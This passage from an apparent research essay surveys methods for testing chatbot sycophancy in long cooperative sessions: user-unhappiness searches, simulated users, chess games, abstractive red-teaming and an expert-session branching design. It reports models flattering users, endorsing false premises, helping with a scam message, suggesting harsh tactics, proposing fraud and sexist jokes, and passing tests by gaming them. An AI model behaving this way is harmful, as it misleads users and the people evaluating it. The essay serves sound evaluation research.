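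Some of the failures would be hard to find any other way. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but didn't make clear whether that meant a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user ran it and came back upset. Another user grew irritated because ChatGPT had ended eight answers in a row with the same offer of further help. Each offer was harmless on its own, so a grader who read one answer at a time would have passed all eight.

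The search can also catch things the user hasn't noticed. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found the conversation because the message's pleas sounded like distress, which Sheahan calls a "fortunate catch".

Even for ordinary failures, a doubled rate leaves a lot behind. Suppose the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that breaches occur in 10% of those and 5% of the others. Then

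- conversations that turn sour contribute 0.10 × 10% = 1 percentage point
- the others contribute 0.90 × 5% = 4.5 points

The search would look at fewer than one in five of the conversations with a breach.

For flattery, the share is probably even lower, because flattery usually improves the user's mood. A student who is told that her essay is incisive thanks the model and ends the conversation. If her teacher disagrees a week later, her disappointment isn't in the transcript. Such a search would have found few signs of unhappiness among the users who preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o in OpenAI's trial.

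Exceptions occur when the bad advice fails while the user is still there. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT kept suggesting increasingly harsh tactics to a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The problem surfaced because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. If she had replied at once, the same advice might have gone unnoticed.

An expert may be another exception. The historian may be annoyed by the praise for her third chapter and say so, which is the kind of reaction the search is meant to find. But OpenAI draws these conversations only from users whose settings allow it to use their data, and an expert who enjoys the compliment will look like any other satisfied user.

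## Designs for testing long cooperative sessions

A search for unhappy users can find problems only in conversations that have already happened. Researchers can also set up long cooperative sessions themselves, which lets them change one detail at a time and measure what happens to the user as well as what the model writes.

### Testing the user along with the model

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, argue that most safety tests miss harms that build up through repeated use. They give the example of a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each answer passes a safety test, but the student gradually comes to depend on the companion emotionally and for making decisions.

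Their solution is for researchers to write down how they suspect the model's behaviour changes the user, then measure both the behaviour and the change. To study overpraise, for example, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of writers a more flattering model, count how often each writer revises, and have strangers judge the finished texts.

Once an experiment has confirmed that a behaviour affects people, a cheaper automated test can count how often the behaviour occurs, without measuring its effects again. Ibrahim and another group of colleagues did this in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025). A simulated user held hundreds of five-turn conversations with each of four models, and three other models graded the answers for human-like behaviour. To check whether these behaviours changed how people saw a system, the researchers also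 had 1,101 people talk to one that was either highly or minimally human-like. Some behaviours, such as expressing desires, sometimes appeared only after a few turns.

The 2024 proposal reports no experiment of its own. Its main weakness is that studies with live participants are expensive and can expose people to the harm they are meant to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest simulated users for cases where that exposure would be wrong, such as studies of young people's attachment to chatbots.

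A medical trial gives some reason to be wary of using simulated conversations as a substitute. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to work through medical scenarios with a model or with another source of help. In 30 conversations the researchers read closely, people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes misled them. The researchers conclude that neither standard tests nor simulated conversations predict such problems.

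### How well simulated users imitate people

Most simulated users are ordinary chatbots instructed to act like a person. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave seven simulators the tasks that ordinary users had brought to chatbots in 1,000 real conversations. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 crowd workers play customers in 165 customer-service tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators.

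| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Words the user writes per conversation (Liu) | 150 | 309 to 2,102, for chatbots playing a user |
| Messages that are polite (Zhou) | 15.3% | 49.0%, for GPT-4o |
| Messages that are short (Zhou) | 29.0% | 1.0%, for GPT-4o |
| Tasks the customer-service agent completes (Zhou) | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |

The simulators in both studies praised the chatbot more than real users did, volunteered more information and complained less. A sycophancy test that relies on such simulators may put too little pressure on the model, because they seldom object.

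Better instructions don't reliably make simulated users more realistic. When Liu and colleagues gave the chatbots a detailed character to play, the characters revealed even more about themselves, which made them less realistic. A prompt that Zhou and colleagues based on their own findings made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

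Training a simulator on real users' messages looks more promising, though the evidence conflicts. UserLM, a small model trained this way, was generally the most realistic in Liu's study, but it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. In Zhou's study it scored only 62.0, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator and 92.7 for people. Zhou and colleagues think that specialised simulators like UserLM have difficulty following detailed instructions. That would be a serious handicap in playing a historian with a particular archive and a theory about it.

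Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging results in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers got help with mathematics or with writing a document. They gave a simulator a profile of each worker, describing what the person knew and wanted and how they tended to write. Ratings of the assistants based on the simulated conversations correlated with the workers' own ratings at 0.77 in mathematics and 0.70 in writing, at less than 3% of the cost. Without the profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55.

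These correlations are between averages over groups of conversations, so they show that simulators can roughly rank assistants, but not that they can reproduce a particular person's session. The profiles also came from the real conversations, so a real person had to talk to a model first. Expertise is even harder to simulate, because a test writer can tell a simulated historian that her third chapter is thin, but the simulator will point out only the flaws that the test writer thought of.

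Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of models holds. This also seems sensible for testing sycophancy, provided the people can judge the work.

### Games with checkable answers

A game can remove the need for both a simulated user and a grader. In *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026), two models work together on a puzzle, each with information the other can't see. In the chess version, each model sees one position from the same game, and they have to work out which position came first. The right answer is known, so a program can score the result.

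The researchers fixed the total amount the players could write and varied the number of turns from 2 to 16. Players could spread any two-turn conversation over sixteen turns, so extra turns should never lower the score. But in most games, scores stayed flat or fell as turns increased. The clearest exception was a game of finding a shared acquaintance, where the models did better with more turns mainly because they could make more guesses.

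Eisenstein and colleagues then asked whether sycophancy was the cause. In eight-turn chess conversations, a player sometimes suggested an answer before committing to it, and the researchers checked whether its partner accepted the suggestion. Of the accepted suggestions, 90% were correct for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both above the models' overall accuracy. They conclude that the models accept suggestions selectively.

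That is true, but the percentages make the models look more discerning than they are. Pro accepted wrong suggestions at chance rate, and Flash accepted them more often than that. Suppose players make 200 suggestions, of which 170 are right, and their partners accept 80% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The partners accept 136 right suggestions and 15 wrong ones, so 90% of the suggestions they accept are right, even though they reject only half of the wrong ones.

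A grader that read whole conversations found sycophancy in 16–20% of them, depending on the model. Usually one player had endorsed a false or unsupported premise. In one conversation, a player apologised for misspeaking about a bishop and then repeated the same claim. The pair still got the right answer, so a test that scored only answers would have missed the sycophancy. In a real collaboration, a false premise the model endorses along the way may end up in the published work.

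The design's main weakness as a test of cooperative use is that no people take part, so neither player has a reputation to protect or a favourite theory. The sycophancy results come only from chess, and the grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models under test. A version for experts could give a historian and a model different letters from the same correspondence and ask them to put the letters in order. If the researchers knew the dates, they could check the answer and see whether the model dropped good evidence when the historian disagreed.

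### Searching for ordinary requests that go wrong

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) use attack methods to find friendly requests on which a model fails. They search for categories of request that lead to failures, such as questions about the disadvantages of Paris, instead of a single prompt that breaks the model.

One design uses two models trained using 1.4 million real messages. The first writes descriptions of categories of requests, and the second writes realistic requests that fit them. For each category, the tested model answers 16 requests, and a reward model scores how badly each answer breaks a principle such as "The assistant should not be sexist." The average is the category's score. The design then searches for categories with worse scores, either by training the category writer on these scores or by having a strong model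 work out what the worst requests have in common. A filter can exclude requests that openly ask for bad behaviour.

Across seven models and 12 principles, the search found failures that few testers would have thought to look for. People who ask for "grey market" business ideas want something unofficial but legal, but when asked for ten brief ideas of this kind in the car trade, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested staging accidents and forging titles. Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist jokes when asked for funny names for women's courses. Rahn and colleagues also report that a request for a timeline of future technology was far more likely to produce predictions of AI ruling humanity if it was in Chinese and asked for a list.

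In every setting tested, the search found categories with higher failure rates than random sampling did with the same number of requests. But how often those failures occur in practice also depends on how common such requests are.

The method's main weakness here is that it can't find failures that appear only in long sessions, because its training data contained only the first message of each conversation. Its 12 principles also didn't include sycophancy. Researchers could extend the search to categories of session, such as "The user has worked on the draft for months. The draft has a gap in its argument." The reward model would then have to distinguish deserved praise from flattery. If it couldn't, the search would find categories that the reward model scores incorrectly instead of categories in which the tested model flatters people.

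### Fifty experts with ten sessions each

Deployment Simulation leaves out much of experts' work, and scholars' own accounts come from a few people who chose what to report. Experts could supply the missing sessions by donating their own. In a hypothetical design, fifty experts, five from each of ten fields, would agree in advance to donate their next ten long sessions with a model. Agreeing in advance would stop them from picking the sessions that went especially well or badly.

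1. Each expert works as usual, except that at about turn 5 and turn 40 she shares a short draft the model hasn't seen and asks for an opinion and edits.
2. The researchers copy the conversation up to each of those turns and make three versions of it, as in the table below.
3. The tested model answers all three versions.
4. Two other experts in the field, who don't know which version they are reading, rate how much the model praised the draft, whether it named the main flaw, and which way its edits moved the argument.

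| Version | Whose draft the user says it is | What she says about its argument |
|---|---|---|
| Own draft | hers | she agrees with it |
| Stranger's draft, agreeing | a stranger's | she agrees with it |
| Stranger's draft, disagreeing | a stranger's | she disagrees with it |

The draft itself is identical in all three. If the model praises it more in the first version than in the second, the extra praise is for the author. If its verdict falls between the second and the third, it is following her opinion. Herbert's reader made a similar comparison in fresh sessions, but branching a real session also shows whether the effect grows as the session goes on. With invented marks out of ten for praise,

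growth in favouritism = (own − stranger's at turn 40) − (own − stranger's at turn 5) = (7.6 − 6.2) − (6.4 − 6.1) = 1.1

where both stranger's marks come from the version in which she agrees. A simple rise in praise between the two turns wouldn't mean much, because the second draft may be better. Subtracting the stranger's mark removes most of that difference, so a growth of 1.1 points would suggest value drift in the model.

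Comparing the edits in the stranger's two versions helps show whether the model is deferring to the user's view or steering the argument in the same direction whichever side she takes. Correcting a real mistake would also move the argument the same way in both versions, so the raters have to judge whether each change was warranted.

If the user has already revealed her opinion at turn 12, the researchers must change turn 12 as well, or she will seem to have just changed her mind. Before the raters see an answer, an editor has to replace phrases such as "your draft" and "the author's draft" with neutral ones. Even then, a very warm answer might reveal which version it came from.

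The design's main weakness is that the earlier answers come from whichever model the expert was using. A newer model tested on old sessions may imitate its predecessor, as in OpenAI's replays. To test properly how a new model behaves by turn 40, researchers need experts who have worked with that model for all 40 turns.

### How many sessions are enough

Suppose the raters find no case in which the model approves a draft with a disastrous error. If such a failure occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a useful rule:

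95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 500 independent sessions, the bound is 0.6%. But sessions from one expert aren't independent, because she brings similar problems and asks about them in a similar way. If the correlation between her sessions is 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical,

effective number of sessions = 500 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2) ≈ 179

and the bound rises to 3 ÷ 179, or about 1.7%. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and a study that found no failures couldn't estimate it from them. The table shows how much depends on the number of experts.

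| Experts | Sessions each | Total sessions | Effective sessions | Upper bound if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 179 | 1.7% |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 240 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 278 | 1.1% |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.6% |

Doubling the number of experts and halving the sessions from each raises the effective number of sessions more than having the original fifty donate ten times as many. With fifty experts, that number can never exceed 50 ÷ 0.2 = 250, however many sessions each donates. But recruiting experts is harder than collecting more sessions from each one, so a real study would probably have to compromise.

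All these bounds assume that the raters recognise every failure. If they catch only 80%, the bound of 1.7% becomes 2.1%. The bounds also apply only to experts and tasks like those in the sample.

Fifty experts donating 500 sessions would probably not be enough to catch rare failures. Anthropic's study of disempowerment found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in about one in 1,300 conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that rare at least once, researchers would need about 3 × 1,300 = 3,900 independent sessions. They would need nearly 11,000 if each expert donated ten, because sessions from the same expert are not independent. The 500 sessions would have only about a 13% chance of including one such failure.

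The design is much better at measuring common tendencies. If the difference in praise between a user's own draft and a stranger's has a standard deviation of 2 points, 179 effective sessions are enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.3 points. A developer could learn whether a model generally favours its user, but should look for rare disasters in real traffic or through red-teaming.

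### Privacy, cost and disagreement

Experts' sessions contain unpublished results, patients' details and other people's letters. The expert can consent for herself but not for the people she writes about. Removing names and places may not protect them in a small field, and removing much more could make the session less realistic. She could wait until her work is published, but by then the model being tested may have been trained on it. It is probably safest to keep the sessions on a secure system and show raters only the draft and the answer, though someone would still have to read the earlier turns to edit them.

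Rating the answers would probably cost more than the sessions, most of which experts would have held anyway. Five hundred sessions, each with two branching points and three versions of the answer at each point, would produce 3,000 answers. If two raters each spent ten minutes on every answer, the rating would take 1,000 hours and cost $100,000 at $100 an hour. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on their 909 conversations, but they paid crowd workers $20 an hour.

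Raters will also disagree. In Dou's writing task, 78.5% of pairs of crowd workers who had used the same assistant on the same topic gave it different ratings, and 41.9% differed by more than one point out of ten. Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between their conversations. Experts rating identical answers might agree more often, though scholars disagree about what makes an argument good. Having the same person rate all three versions, weeks apart and in random order, would cancel out much of the difference between harsh and generous raters. Having raters list a draft's main flaws before they read any answers would also help keep them from dismissing a flaw they had already noticed because an answer was persuasive.

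### Biased graders and training to the test

A model could do the rating far more cheaply, but it may share the tested model's faults. In Zhou's study, GPT-5.1 gave much higher ratings than people did for how human the agent seemed and whether they would use it again. Dou and colleagues found no evidence that the models they tried as raters favoured their own answers. Even without that bias, a model could still overrate polished answers.

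General leniency in the grader does little harm in the branching design, because it raises the marks for every version alike. A bias toward giving authors extra encouragement is more dangerous, because the grader would not mark answers down for the extra praise. Researchers could check for this bias by having experts rate a random sample of the answers and testing whether their ratings show the same differences between versions as the grader's.

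Developers will also be tempted to train on a useful test. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, show how this can go wrong. They trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, keeping everything else the same, and then had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a chatbot playing the user scored higher in training but beat the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. The copy trained with a simulator built from real users' messages beat it 58% of the time. On a separate benchmark of real requests, the gap between the two copies was largest in creative writing, role playing and editing, and they were about equal in mathematics and coding. Training on a poor imitation of users therefore seems to help least in open-ended work, where long cooperative sessions matter most.

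A model could learn to pass the branching test by giving the user and the stranger equally lukewarm praise, so the test should include some excellent drafts. Developers could also train the model on sessions from eight of the ten fields and hold out the other two. If favouritism disappeared only in the eight training fields, the model would probably have learned to pass the test without becoming impartial in general.
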